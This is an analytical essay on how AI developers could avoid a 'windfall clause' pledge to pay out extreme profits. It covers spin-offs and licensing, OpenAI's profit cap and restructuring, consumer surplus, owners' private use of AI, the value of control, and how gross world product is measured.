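A rival that wanted a signatory's technology but not its obligations could license its models and hire its researchers. The signatory would still exist, but with little left besides its pledge. The licence fee would count as the signatory's profit. The salaries and shares offered to the researchers would not, because a company doesn't own its staff and can't charge for them. If the founders moved too, they would benefit from a low licence fee and generous pay. Other shareholders would object unless the rival paid them off as well.

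Unilever eventually used a spin-off to escape a different kind of promise. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts the case from a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the next few months.

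In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the Ben & Jerry's brand in Israel, so the brand's independent directors could no longer withhold a licence. Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses, after which the directors could impose no more costs on it. The case differs from an AI company's profit pledge in some ways. The promise concerned a social mission instead of money, and Unilever may well have had other reasons to leave the ice cream business. Unilever's promise also left with the business, whereas a signatory would want to move the valuable business out and leave the promise behind. But Unilever kept the arrangement for two decades while it cost little, and worked around it within about a year of its becoming very expensive.

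### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's capped-profit structure is a much closer comparison, because it was a promise by an AI developer to give away its extreme profits. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise billions of dollars for computing and staff. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the cap for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and expected a lower multiple in later rounds. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, which implied that the nonprofit would end up with most of the money.

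OpenAI negotiated the caps investor by investor, so outsiders could not work out how much the nonprofit stood to receive. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a law review article by Weiss, repeats a rumour that Microsoft's return on its first $1 billion was capped at 20 times that amount.

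According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post, journalists reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 600 times within ten years. An investor still below the cap in 2025 would never reach it unless the investment grew by more than 20% a year. If the reports were right, OpenAI had reduced what the nonprofit could expect without removing the cap or announcing the change.

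In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace the structure by turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would give up control and receive shares. Investors had pressed for the change. Weiss cites a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round depended on OpenAI restructuring and removing the cap within two years. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* adds that investors in the last two rounds could reportedly demand tens of billions of dollars back if the nonprofit kept control past certain deadlines.

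Critics of the plan, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block it, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but still intended to drop the caps. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that they had made sense when it seemed that one effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might dominate. This is an odd reason to remove them, because if competition was going to keep returns below the caps, they would cost investors nothing. Investors may simply have disliked the complexity, but their insistence on removing the caps suggests that some thought the caps might limit their returns.

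### Who agreed, and what the nonprofit received

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, valued the nonprofit's new shares at about $130 billion and said the nonprofit would receive more if the company reached a certain valuation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. Microsoft received a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025). All shareholders now hold the same kind of stock, which rises in value in proportion to the company's success. Weiss cautiously reads this as a sign that OpenAI removed or changed the caps, whose details it never published.

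OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as its beneficiary, so the people the cap was supposed to benefit had no vote. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents them. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year, used an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and aimed partly to ensure fair financial treatment for the nonprofit. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the recapitalization, relying partly on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were financially "fair or reasonable" for the nonprofit.

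Microsoft also had to agree. It had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly claimed about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder, which calls the two companies' provisional agreement of September 2025 an essential step. The nonprofit's board had to approve too. Gioino reports that nearly all the nonprofit's directors now also sit on the company's board, so in practice much the same people represent both the company that made the promise and the nonprofit that was to benefit from it.

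### An excess given up, or a gamble exchanged for shares

Whether the nonprofit did well depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays its owners. Suppose the caps on payouts to all investors and employees totaled $2 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received nothing until they had been paid in full. Its stake after the restructuring was about 26%. The table compares the two arrangements, in trillions of dollars.

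| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's amount with the caps | Nonprofit's amount with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 2.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 18 | 5.2 |

The $2 trillion figure is hypothetical because OpenAI never disclosed the real total. The nonprofit may also have had some claim on profits below the caps. With any plausible figures, though, the nonprofit gains from the exchange if OpenAI is merely very successful, and loses most of what it would otherwise have received if OpenAI becomes as dominant as its founders once hoped.

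Critics can therefore say that the nonprofit gave up the excess, which was the whole point of the cap. If the only possible totals were $1 trillion and $20 trillion, the old claim would have been worth more on average as long as the larger total had at least a 2% chance. Many people who worry about AI and inequality would put the chance higher.

Defenders can answer that the old claim was worth less than it appeared. If the caps rose by 20% a year for ten years, the $2 trillion would become $12.4 trillion, and the nonprofit would do better under the caps only if the total passed $16.7 trillion. The caps might also have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, which would have left less to share. And the nonprofit had almost nothing to spend while it waited. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on its tax filing,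 which shows that the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with shares, and rights to shares, worth $167 billion. Taylor announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI.

Both accounts seem fair, and a reasonable trustee might have accepted the exchange. But the critics' point matters more for a windfall clause, because the clause exists only for the extreme outcomes in which the nonprofit now receives less. The change happened because OpenAI needed money, investors disliked the promise, and everyone with the power to object eventually accepted different terms. OpenAI didn't hide any profits or break a contract.

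### Making the promise follow the AI

The most direct protection is a successor clause, which would bar the signatory from transferring its AI to anybody who had not first joined the windfall clause. It would cover sales, spin-offs, mergers and exclusive licences at any price, since the most damaging transfers happen while the AI still looks cheap. A list of what the signatory cannot transfer freely, such as its most capable models and the research needed to build the next ones, would work better than a minimum price.

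A successor clause needs a rule about the purchase price. If the signatory pays on an $18.4 trillion sale and the buyer then pays on the profits, the distributor collects twice on the same earnings. Exempting the sale prevents this, but the buyer will write off what it paid. Writing it off over ten years would reduce the buyer's yearly profit from $3 trillion to about $1.16 trillion and its yearly payout from $370.8 billion to about $10.4 billion. The distributor should therefore exempt the sale only if the buyer ignores the purchase price when calculating its profit under the clause.

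Buyers will offer less if a successor clause binds them to the pledge. A signatory in financial trouble might find no buyer at all, and valuable technology could go to waste. The distributor could waive the clause in such a case, perhaps in return for a share of the buyer's later profits. The clause also can't stop researchers from resigning and joining a rival, and a rule that barred them from doing so would be unfair to them.

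The distributor can use its rights only if it learns of a transfer in time. California's agreement with OpenAI offers a model. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets or to change its charter in certain ways. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice, including all the material facts, before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

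These terms have gaps that a distributor should avoid copying. The 21-day rule does not mention asset sales. The nonprofit's approval rights last only as long as it holds its special shares, which its own board can give up. Three weeks is very little time to value an AI business, given that Delaware spent more than a year reviewing a single restructuring. A distributor might ask for six months and the right to delay a transfer until an independent valuer has reported.

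The hardest part of the pledge to draft is the rule for changing it. The rules of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose a majority of the company's directors, let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Shareholders with a similar right over a windfall clause would use it as soon as a large payout looked likely. Yet a pledge nobody could change might become harmful over several decades. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves want a signatory to be able to ask an independent body to replace part of the clause with a suitable tax.

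The distributor's consent is necessary but may not be enough. A distributor that has gone thirty years without income could easily be tempted to give up a claim worth $2 trillion for an immediate $50 billion, especially if the signatory helped choose its directors. The clause could also require a court or public official to approve any such exchange, after a published valuation that includes the unlikely outcomes in which the distributor would have received the most. Even approved terms may still be changed later. Fried told Gioino it wouldn't surprise him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 terms should those terms get in the way of selling its shares to the public.

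## Value taken as free use, low prices or control instead of profit

A signatory can also owe nothing without hiding, delaying or selling anything, if the value of its AI never becomes profit. The systems in the running example are worth $9 trillion a year to their users, but the clause counts only the $3 trillion of that which the company earns as profit.

Ordinary customers keep another $4 trillion as consumer surplus. The company's owners and managers could take value by using the AI themselves instead of selling it. They could also gain control over other people, institutions such as governments and newspapers, or the technology itself. For example, a founder who uses an unreleased model to find a treatment for his own illness benefits from the AI without controlling anyone. He would have control if he could decide which governments get the model, even if he never used it himself.

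### Selling at cost to everybody

If the company cuts its prices until its revenue just covers its $2 trillion of costs, its profit and payout both fall to zero. The users' surplus rises from $4 trillion to $7 trillion, or more if lower prices attract new customers. As with a smaller price cut, the shareholders lose far more than the payout they save, so they have not gamed the promise.

Low prices may not achieve what the promise was for. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the money to help people who lose their jobs to AI, and to reach countries that have no successful AI company to tax. Low prices help people according to how much they use AI. A bank that replaces its clerks with AI might save billions, while a dismissed clerk saves a few dollars a month on a chatbot. The bank may pass its savings on to its customers if it has strong competitors, but the clerk would probably still prefer a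 direct payment.

Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that they captured about 2.2% of it in the United States in the second half of the twentieth century. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites his result as around 3%. At 2.2%, a company would have to create about $136 trillion of value a year to earn $3 trillion. That is more than the world's output, though not strictly impossible, because GWP leaves out most consumer surplus. A company that created $9 trillion of value and kept 2.2% would earn $198 billion and owe only $780 million.

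Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy that includes many inventions rivals soon copied, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind a company that rivals cannot catch. Nordhaus's estimate is therefore a better guide to how rare windfall profits will be than to what a company with no serious rivals would charge.

### How much AI users keep today

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the surplus from current AI tools by survey. They asked American users whether they would give up ChatGPT, Claude and all similar tools for a month in return for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. They estimated from the share who refused each amount that the average user would want $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying this by 115 million users and twelve months gives an annual surplus of $172 billion, up from $116 billion. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's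 *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure at $183 billion for July 2026, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with about $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, a figure based on a forecast. On those numbers, users keep about 92% of the value. Collis, a co-author, reached a similar 93% for 2024 in a separate presentation. Both comparisons count revenue as the companies' gain without subtracting their costs, and the $14.2 billion leaves out sales to businesses. If users in the running example also kept 92% of the $9 trillion, they would pay $720 billion. Profit could not exceed that, so the payout would be at most $6 billion.

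The survey also shows that low prices spread the gains unevenly. The median user would give up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% of respondents would not do so even for $500. If everyone valued the tools as the median user does, the yearly surplus would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Most of the measured benefit therefore goes to a minority who value the tools very highly. Regular use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation, and income was only weakly related to it, so this minority is not simply the rich. But nothing suggests that they are the people a distributor would choose to help.

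These are answers to a hypothetical question, and people might behave differently if they actually lost their chatbot. A bigger problem for a windfall clause is that the question was about losing every AI tool at once, whereas a user who lost one company's tool could switch to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of different tools, which suggests that many would lose little by switching. A signatory seeking credit for its customers' surplus could fairly claim only the part that would disappear if it closed. That part would be larger if the company had no rivals, but such a company could also raise its prices whenever it liked.

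### When the customers are the owners

The company could instead sell at cost only to businesses that its shareholders own, which would resell the service to the public for the usual $5 trillion. The company would again report $2 trillion of revenue, no profit and no payout. Its shareholders would receive the full $3 trillion through their other businesses, and the public would gain nothing from the low price. This is avoidance, and the obvious remedy is a rule against below-market prices to affiliates. The company's income statement would look exactly like that of a company that sold at cost to everybody, so a distributor should check who is allowed to buy before giving a signatory credit for low prices.

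A large investor can also be a customer. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* notes that Microsoft both invested in OpenAI and built OpenAI's technology into its own products. Any profit from those products belonged to Microsoft, so OpenAI's cap on investors' returns did not apply to it.

Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology separately from its share of the profits. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms over seven years. For most of that time, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This history suggests that a sophisticated investor values access to an AI company's technology in its own right, and a promise about profits doesn't cover that access. The history does not show that Microsoft paid too little.

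### Keeping the AI for the owners

A company could stop selling its AI and use it only for its owners' projects. If the projects produced something the company could sell, such as a new drug, the proceeds would count as profit. If the owners wanted longer lives or more beautiful houses, there would be no profit to count. The company would report a loss of $2 trillion a year, which the owners would have to cover. They might do that if they wanted the results badly enough, but not just to avoid the payout.

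A partial switch is more plausible. Suppose the company has computing capacity that it could sell to customers for $500 billion. Above the 1% line, shareholders would keep $400 billion of that. If using the capacity for their own project is worth $420 billion to them, they gain $20 billion by not selling, and the distributor loses $100 billion. Without the clause, they would have sold the capacity and kept the full $500 billion.

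The temptation is much stronger for a founder who owns only part of the company. With a 10% stake, he bears $40 billion of the $400 billion loss, so he gains from any personal project worth more than that to him, even if the other shareholders lose $360 billion. Without the clause, the project would have to be worth more than $50 billion to him. Most of his incentive comes from spending other shareholders' money, and the clause adds only a little.

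There is good evidence that owners behave like this on a small scale. Leite (2025), in *The Firm as Tax Shelter*, used Portuguese electronic invoices to follow people who became owners or senior managers of companies. *Business owners often use their firms as tax shelters*, Leite's summary for Equitable Growth, reports that their recorded personal spending fell by up to 36%, although their reported income fell by only 3.7% in the first year and then recovered. Spending at supermarkets and garages fell by nearly half. Spending on private schools and household utilities, which is harder to pass off as a business cost, did not fall.

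The companies seem to have been paying instead. They spent 10% more on hotels and restaurants in the month of the owner's birthday, but no more than usual in the birthday month of a randomly chosen employee. Leite estimates that the Portuguese government loses at least 1% of GDP in revenue this way, and says rules against the practice are "almost impossible to enforce" because so many purchases could be either business or personal.

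Most of the effect in Portugal came from owners of small private companies, who saved about 45% in tax, more than double the 20% at stake under the clause. At an AI company with a profit of $3 trillion, a founder's dinners would also make no visible difference to that profit. But his personal use of computing, unlike his dining, has no natural limit. A log of that use might be as hard to interpret as a restaurant bill, since a founder who asks a model about a disease could be seeking treatment for himself or developing a product.

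### Models that nobody outside can buy

The leading developers have unreleased models and use AI for much of their own research. No customer pays for this work, so it has no market price, but much of its value should still show up in profit eventually. If AI uses $50 billion of chips and electricity to do research that would have cost $500 billion in salaries, the company's profit is $450 billion higher than if it had hired people to do it. If the research leads to a better model, the company can also sell that model.

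The clause misses the value of what a company makes if insiders use it and the company never sells it. An unreleased model appears in the accounts mostly as past research costs, however capable it is. A founder could use it to choose his personal investments while the company reported a loss. *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) describes an older version of this, in which an executive learns of a business opportunity through his job and pursues it through another company he owns. Companies can also have good reasons to hold a model back, such as finding out whether it is safe, so a distributor could not treat every unreleased model as evasion.

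In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined a happy future in which OpenAI ends up without profits. Its nonprofit board pays the investors their capped return, parts with them, and goes back to running the AI for humanity. The AI solves everybody's problems, nobody needs to buy anything, and capitalism ends. OpenAI had itself warned in its operating agreement, which Stratechery quotes, that it might never make a profit and was free to reinvest all its cash. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes another of OpenAI's warnings, that "it may be difficult to know what role money will play".

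In Levine's story, a windfall clause would pay nothing, but nobody would mind because the outcome would serve the clause's purpose better than any payout could. But the company's accounts would look much like those of a company that kept its AI for its owners, because neither would have any sales. Which of these happens depends entirely on what the board does after paying the investors, who would get the same amount even if the directors kept the AI for themselves.

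### What buyers pay for control

Dyck and Zingales found a way to measure the value of some of the benefits that only a controlling shareholder enjoys. Buyers of a controlling stake often pay more per share than the market price. Since ordinary shares all receive the same dividends, the extra should reflect what the buyer expects to gain from control. In January 1999, for example, investors paid 508 shekels a share for 53% of Israel Corporation, while the market price after the announcement was 363 shekels. They paid a 40% premium on 53% of the shares, so control was worth about 21% of the value of all the company's shares.

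Across 412 such sales in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000, control was worth 14% of a company's share value on average. National averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. The American average was 1.8%, or 3.5% after an adjustment for buyers expected to run the company better than the sellers had. *International private benefits of control* (Nguyen and Liu, 2011) found that the benefits of control fell significantly in later years.

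If investors valued the company in the running example at twenty times its profit, it would be worth $60 trillion. Control at the adjusted American rate would be worth $2.1 trillion, or about $210 billion a year at a 10% discount rate. If the clause counted this as profit, the payout would rise by $42 billion. At the international average of 14%, it would rise by $168 billion.

I would not put much weight on either figure for an AI company, and neither should a distributor.

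The buyers in these sales were paying for things like perks, favourable deals with their other businesses and useful information. None was buying a technology that governments depended on. The method also measures only what a buyer expects to be able to take without being stopped, which depends on local conditions. Dyck and Zingales found that control was worth less where more people read newspapers and where companies complied better with tax law. They suggest that tax inspectors incidentally protect small shareholders, because inspectors and shareholders both want to know what a company really earned. A distributor would benefit from the same inspectors, unless the signatory became powerful enough to discourage them.

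### Power and the money it needs

Finally, the company could spend its whole $3 trillion surplus on political influence. If it records that spending as a cost, it reports no profit and owes nothing. This is avoidance if the owners wanted the influence for themselves. If the drafters barred signatories from deducting political spending, the company would owe $370.8 billion. But it could keep its promise by paying that in full and still have $2.63 trillion to spend on politics. That spending would make it more dangerous to the public than most companies that broke the promise.

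O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the clause shares out the profits from AI but "does not distribute control of it", and say they largely avoided the question of who ought to control advanced AI. They also list the concentration of political power among the dangers of extreme wealth, and say the clause would mildly reduce a successful company's power by taking some of its money.

A defender of the clause could reply that a company that wants to use its power must first sell something to pay for it, since advanced AI needs chips and electricity, and campaigns need staff and advertising. This reply has considerable merit. The company in the running example must spend $2 trillion a year just to keep its systems running, and few owners could pay that without customers.

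However, the reply shows only that the company needs revenue, while the clause applies to profit. A company that sold to everybody at cost would cover its $2 trillion in costs and owe nothing. It might also be the most powerful company in the world, because every hospital and ministry would depend on its service and no rival could match its prices. The low prices that gave customers a surplus would also give the company control. Some uses of power also cost very little. If an AI could hold a persuasive conversation with a voter for a dollar, reaching 100 million voters would cost $100 million, or about 0.003% of the company's profit. Threatening to cut off a government's access would cost nothing unless the company had to carry out the threat.

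The payout could become a source of control. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post, argues that in practice a company's chief executive would decide where the donations went. It suggests that for a very rich person with political interests, directing a fortune labelled as philanthropy is roughly as good as owning it. In the running example, a founder with a 10% stake would have $300 billion of the profit without the clause, or $263 billion with it and a say in where another $371 billion went.

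Commenters replied that the 2020 report proposes paying the money to a trust that the company does not control. The post's author answered that, to their knowledge, no company had set up such a trust, and that managers would have a lot of discretion over its makeup. An independent distributor seems to answer the objection in principle, but it has to be independent before the windfall arrives. Afterwards, with $371 billion a year at stake, the founder would have a strong incentive to choose its directors.

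### Which of these values a clause could count

Consumer surplus is the easiest of these values to estimate, but probably the worst to base a payout on. If the clause added the $4 trillion of surplus to the $3 trillion of profit, the company would owe $1.17 trillion. A company that sold to everybody at cost would owe the same amount, because its customers' surplus would be $7 trillion, but it would have no profit to pay with. It would have to raise its prices to fund the payout, which would take money from the people it was already helping.

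A clause could reasonably count the owners' own use of the AI. The company would log the computing used for its owners' and managers' own purposes and treat it as a sale at the price outsiders pay. In the earlier example, using $500 billion of capacity privately would then add $100 billion to the payout, just as selling it would, so the owners would do better to sell it than to use it for a project worth $420 billion. Research for the company's own products should be exempt, because the clause will count any profit from those products. The exemption would give the owners a reason to describe their projects as research, so an independent auditor would have to check a sample of them.

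Unreleased models are harder to value because outsiders don't pay for them. The price of the company's best released model could serve as a minimum. A bolder approach would be to estimate what a model could earn if the company sold it. OpenAI and Microsoft tried something similar. Willison cites a report that their 2023 agreement would have treated AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The test depended on what the systems could earn, so a model might have met it before earning anything.

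In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, they announced terms that no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress. Both companies had excellent lawyers and full access to the technology, yet they gave up on tying their terms to such a test. A distributor with neither advantage should be wary of relying on one.

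Control is even harder to price. The premium that Dyck and Zingales measured appears only when somebody sells a controlling stake, and a founder may never sell. They also describe a method that would give a new figure every day, by comparing the prices of two classes of shares with different voting rights. But small investors pay extra for votes only because they might later sell them to somebody fighting for control. If the founder already has a majority of the votes, investors have no reason to expect a fight, so the votes on the market could be almost worthless even if his control were worth trillions.

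Dyck and Zingales argue that a controlling shareholder can take value for himself only when other shareholders cannot prove it in court, because otherwise they would sue to stop him. A distributor would need the same proof to add that value to the payout. So, at least in a company with outside shareholders, the benefits the distributor could count most easily are the ones shareholders would already have prevented.

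Even a perfect price for control would only increase the payout, and the founder would still be in charge. To share control, other people would need votes. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone in the world a vote on how to use them, but they expect directors to resist. Companies commonly use a defence called a poison pill to stop anybody from acquiring more than 10% or 15% of their shares, which is far less than the fund would need. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider paying the windfall itself in shares, but they recommend shares without votes.

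## World output as the yardstick

The payout depends on gross world product (GWP) as well as the signatory's profit. Companies can't rewrite the national accounts behind GWP, which makes it look like the safest number in the formula, but there are several versions of it. GWP may also grow fastest in the years when people most need the payout, and that growth would make any given profit a smaller share of it.

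### How the figure is put together

Each country's statistical agency estimates GDP in its own currency, and international organisations convert the estimates to dollars and add them up. The IMF does this for 197 economies and publishes its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) every spring and autumn. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest the World Bank as a possible source for the clause. The Bank released GDP for 2025 on July 1, 2026, according to its *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026), so a signatory whose financial year ends in December would wait six months for the figure.

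Parts of the total are guesswork. The IMF has left Syria out since 2011 for lack of data, and has relied on its own staff's estimates for most Venezuelan figures since 2018. When Nigeria began counting more of its informal and digital businesses, its measured GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8%. Nigeria is too small for this to change the world total much, but a change in international accounting standards could have a larger effect. The Norwegian government's *The Long-term global outlook for interest rates* reports that one such change typically raised European countries' recent GDP by 1% to 6%. If a future standard added 3% to world output, the payout in the running example would fall by about $7 billion.

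Routine revisions are smaller. In December 2025 the World Bank put GWP for 2024 at $110.98 trillion, according to *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2025), a page in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. By June 2026 its figure for 2024 was $111.67 trillion. A revision of that size would save the signatory about $1.3 billion. The IMF also raised its figures for every year from 2018 to 2025 between its October 2025 and April 2026 editions. If revisions usually raise GWP, a signatory would want the right to reopen old payouts. The contract could instead use the figure published on a set date and allow one later correction.

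### Market rates or purchasing power

The choice of exchange rate matters far more. Market rates are the rates at which people trade currencies. Purchasing-power-parity (PPP) rates are based on what money buys in each country. A haircut costs less in Mumbai than in New York, so Indian haircuts have a higher dollar value at PPP rates than at market rates. World output is much bigger at PPP rates because prices are low in many large countries.

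Here is what a signatory with $3 trillion of profit would owe on different published figures for 2025:

| Measure of world output in 2025 | GWP, in trillions of dollars | Payout, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| IMF forecast of October 2025, market rates | 117.2 | 376.2 |
| IMF figure of April 2026, market rates | 118.2 | 374.3 |
| World Bank figure of June 2026, market rates | 118.4 | 374.0 |
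| IMF figure of April 2026, PPP rates | 210.3 | 198.3 |

Measuring world output at purchasing power parity (PPP), which gives about $200 trillion, rather than at market exchange rates, which give about $120 trillion, cuts the payout from $370.8 billion to $218 billion. A contract that said only "gross world product" would leave $152.8 billion a year open to dispute. Naming the World Bank as the source would not prevent the dispute, because the World Bank publishes both figures. The signatory's lawyers could find respectable support for the larger one. NationStat's *GDP, PPP (current international $)*, a description of the World Bank's series, calls PPP more appropriate than market rates for comparing countries' output and living standards.

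Converting output at purchasing power parity (PPP) rates is less appropriate when the output is compared with a company's profit, because accountants convert profit at market rates. Suppose prices in some country are half the American level, and one company earns the country's entire income, worth $1 trillion at market rates. At PPP rates the country's output is $2 trillion, so the company would appear to earn only half of it.

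The best argument for PPP rates is that they are steadier than market rates. World output at current market rates fell by $4.5 trillion in 2015, according to StatisticsTimes, even though the world economy was growing. If a signatory's dollar profit stayed the same, a fall like that would add about $8.6 billion to its payout. But a company that sells around the world would probably earn fewer dollars when the dollar is strong, which would partly offset the effect on the payout. PPP rates depend on occasional price surveys. Our World in Data (2026) lists International Comparison Program data published in May 2024 among the sources for the World Bank's PPP figures.

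O'Keefe and colleagues seem to have mixed the two measures. They compared Saudi Aramco's profit with GWP at market rates, but the $268 trillion in their example for 2060 comes from a forecast that uses PPP rates, according to the OECD's *Real GDP long-term forecast*. If the gap between the measures were as wide in 2060 as in 2025, GWP at market rates would be about $151 trillion, and their imaginary company would owe $712 billion instead of $488 billion. The gap could well narrow by then, as poorer countries grow and their prices rise. The people who draft the contract could also mix the measures.

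### A threshold that rises with the world economy

If GWP doubles to $240 trillion and the signatory's profit stays at $3 trillion, the payout falls from $370.8 billion to $141.6 billion. Profit would have to rise by 38%, to about $4.15 trillion, to keep the payout unchanged. Even ordinary growth and inflation raise the thresholds substantially. The IMF projects GWP of $158.4 trillion in 2031, which would reduce the payout on a $3 trillion profit to about $297 billion.

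O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the payout to depend on a company's profits relative to world output, a property they call scale-sensitivity. If a company earns $3 trillion, its profits are 2.5% of a $120 trillion world economy but only 1.25% of a $240 trillion one.

But they also wanted adequacy, their term for a payout in proportion to the problems it is supposed to address. These two aims can conflict. Suppose AI puts 500 million people out of work while doubling world output. That growth would not lower their rent. The smaller payout comes to about $283 for each of them, and the larger one to $742.

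A defender of the clause could answer that a world with an extra $120 trillion of output could support its unemployed in other ways. The distributor loses $229 billion, or about 0.2% of the extra output, and governments could collect many times that in tax. This is a strong reply for workers in countries that share in the growth, but it doesn't help workers elsewhere. Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that the AI boom is already widening economic divides. Extra output in rich countries would raise the threshold for everyone, including people whose governments had gained nothing to tax.

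GWP also favours an AI company because it is a gross figure, meaning statisticians do not subtract the wear on machines and buildings. Company accountants do subtract it when they calculate profits. If the world's AI equipment lost $10 trillion of value a year, that loss would reduce the owners' profits but not GWP. Subtracting it from GWP as well would add about $19 billion to the payout in the running example.

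### Why AI profits could stay small

AI could do most of the world's work and still earn its developers only a small share of the world's income. Tractors do most of the heavy work on farms in rich countries, but tractor makers are not especially rich. Their machines made food cheap, and people spent the savings on other things.

How far this would happen with AI depends partly on how readily people replace other things with it. O'Keefe and colleagues make a related point about wages in a footnote, citing the economist Philippe Aghion and others. If automated and human work are poor substitutes, wages rise as automation spreads because each depends on the other, but if they are good substitutes, the share of income that goes to wages falls.

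A simple model shows how much turns on this. Divide all spending into AI services and everything else. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch between them, then

spending on AI ÷ spending on the rest = k × (price of AI ÷ price of the rest)^(1 − σ)

where k is a constant that reflects how much people want each. Suppose spending starts out evenly divided, and the relative price of AI then falls to a hundredth of what it was. With σ at 0.5, people use ten times as much AI relative to other things but pay a hundredth of the price for it, so its share of spending drops from 50% to about 9%. With σ at 1.5, they use a thousand times as much, and its share rises to 91%.

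Suppose GWP is $240 trillion and that in both cases the signatory has the same technology, collects a quarter of all spending on AI, and has a profit margin of 20%. In the low-σ case it makes a profit of $1.09 trillion, which is less than half a percent of GWP, and owes $8.5 billion. In the high-σ case it makes a profit of $10.9 trillion and owes $1.72 trillion.

Those margins may not last either. If several developers have similar models, they can undercut each other until prices are close to the cost of chips and electricity. The income then goes to whoever owns something that stays scarce, such as power stations, chip factories, well-placed land or the time of a trusted doctor. Some of these owners may make windfall profits, but nobody will have asked them to commit to a payout.

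O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons to expect a single dominant company instead. Large AI companies may have lower costs and more data than small ones, and a system that learns one task may get better at others. But they acknowledge that skills might not transfer well, in which case AI could produce many monopolies, each confined to one industry and perhaps too small to reach the 20% rate.

The managers would much prefer to have the profit, so none of this is gaming. But it means a distributor could collect almost nothing from a transformed economy even if every signatory complied fully.

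### What a signatory could do about the denominator

A signatory has almost no power over the world output statistic. Its own sales add to world output, but even raising that output by $3 trillion would save it only $5.7 billion. Booking profit in Ireland instead of America moves GDP from one country to the other and leaves the world total at market exchange rates about the same. Pressuring a national statistical agency would be risky, and few economies are large enough to make it worthwhile.

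The wording of the contract offers much more room for avoidance. The drafters have to specify whether world output is converted at market exchange rates or purchasing power parity, and whether it is in current prices. StatisticsTimes puts world output for 2023 at $92.8 trillion in 2015 prices, while the World Bank's figure in current dollars is $107.3 trillion. If the contract divided current profits by output at 2015 prices, a company with $3 trillion of profit would owe almost $28 billion too much. Drafting mistakes can hurt either side, and each side's lawyers will notice the ones that help their client.

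The accounting year is a subtler problem. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a year's profit with GWP "for that year", but companies choose when their financial years end. If a signatory's year ends on January 31, 2026, it earned nearly all its profit in 2025. Comparing that profit with 2026's larger GWP would save it about $15.5 billion on the IMF's April figures. If AI were expanding the world economy by 30% a year, the saving would be around $69 billion.

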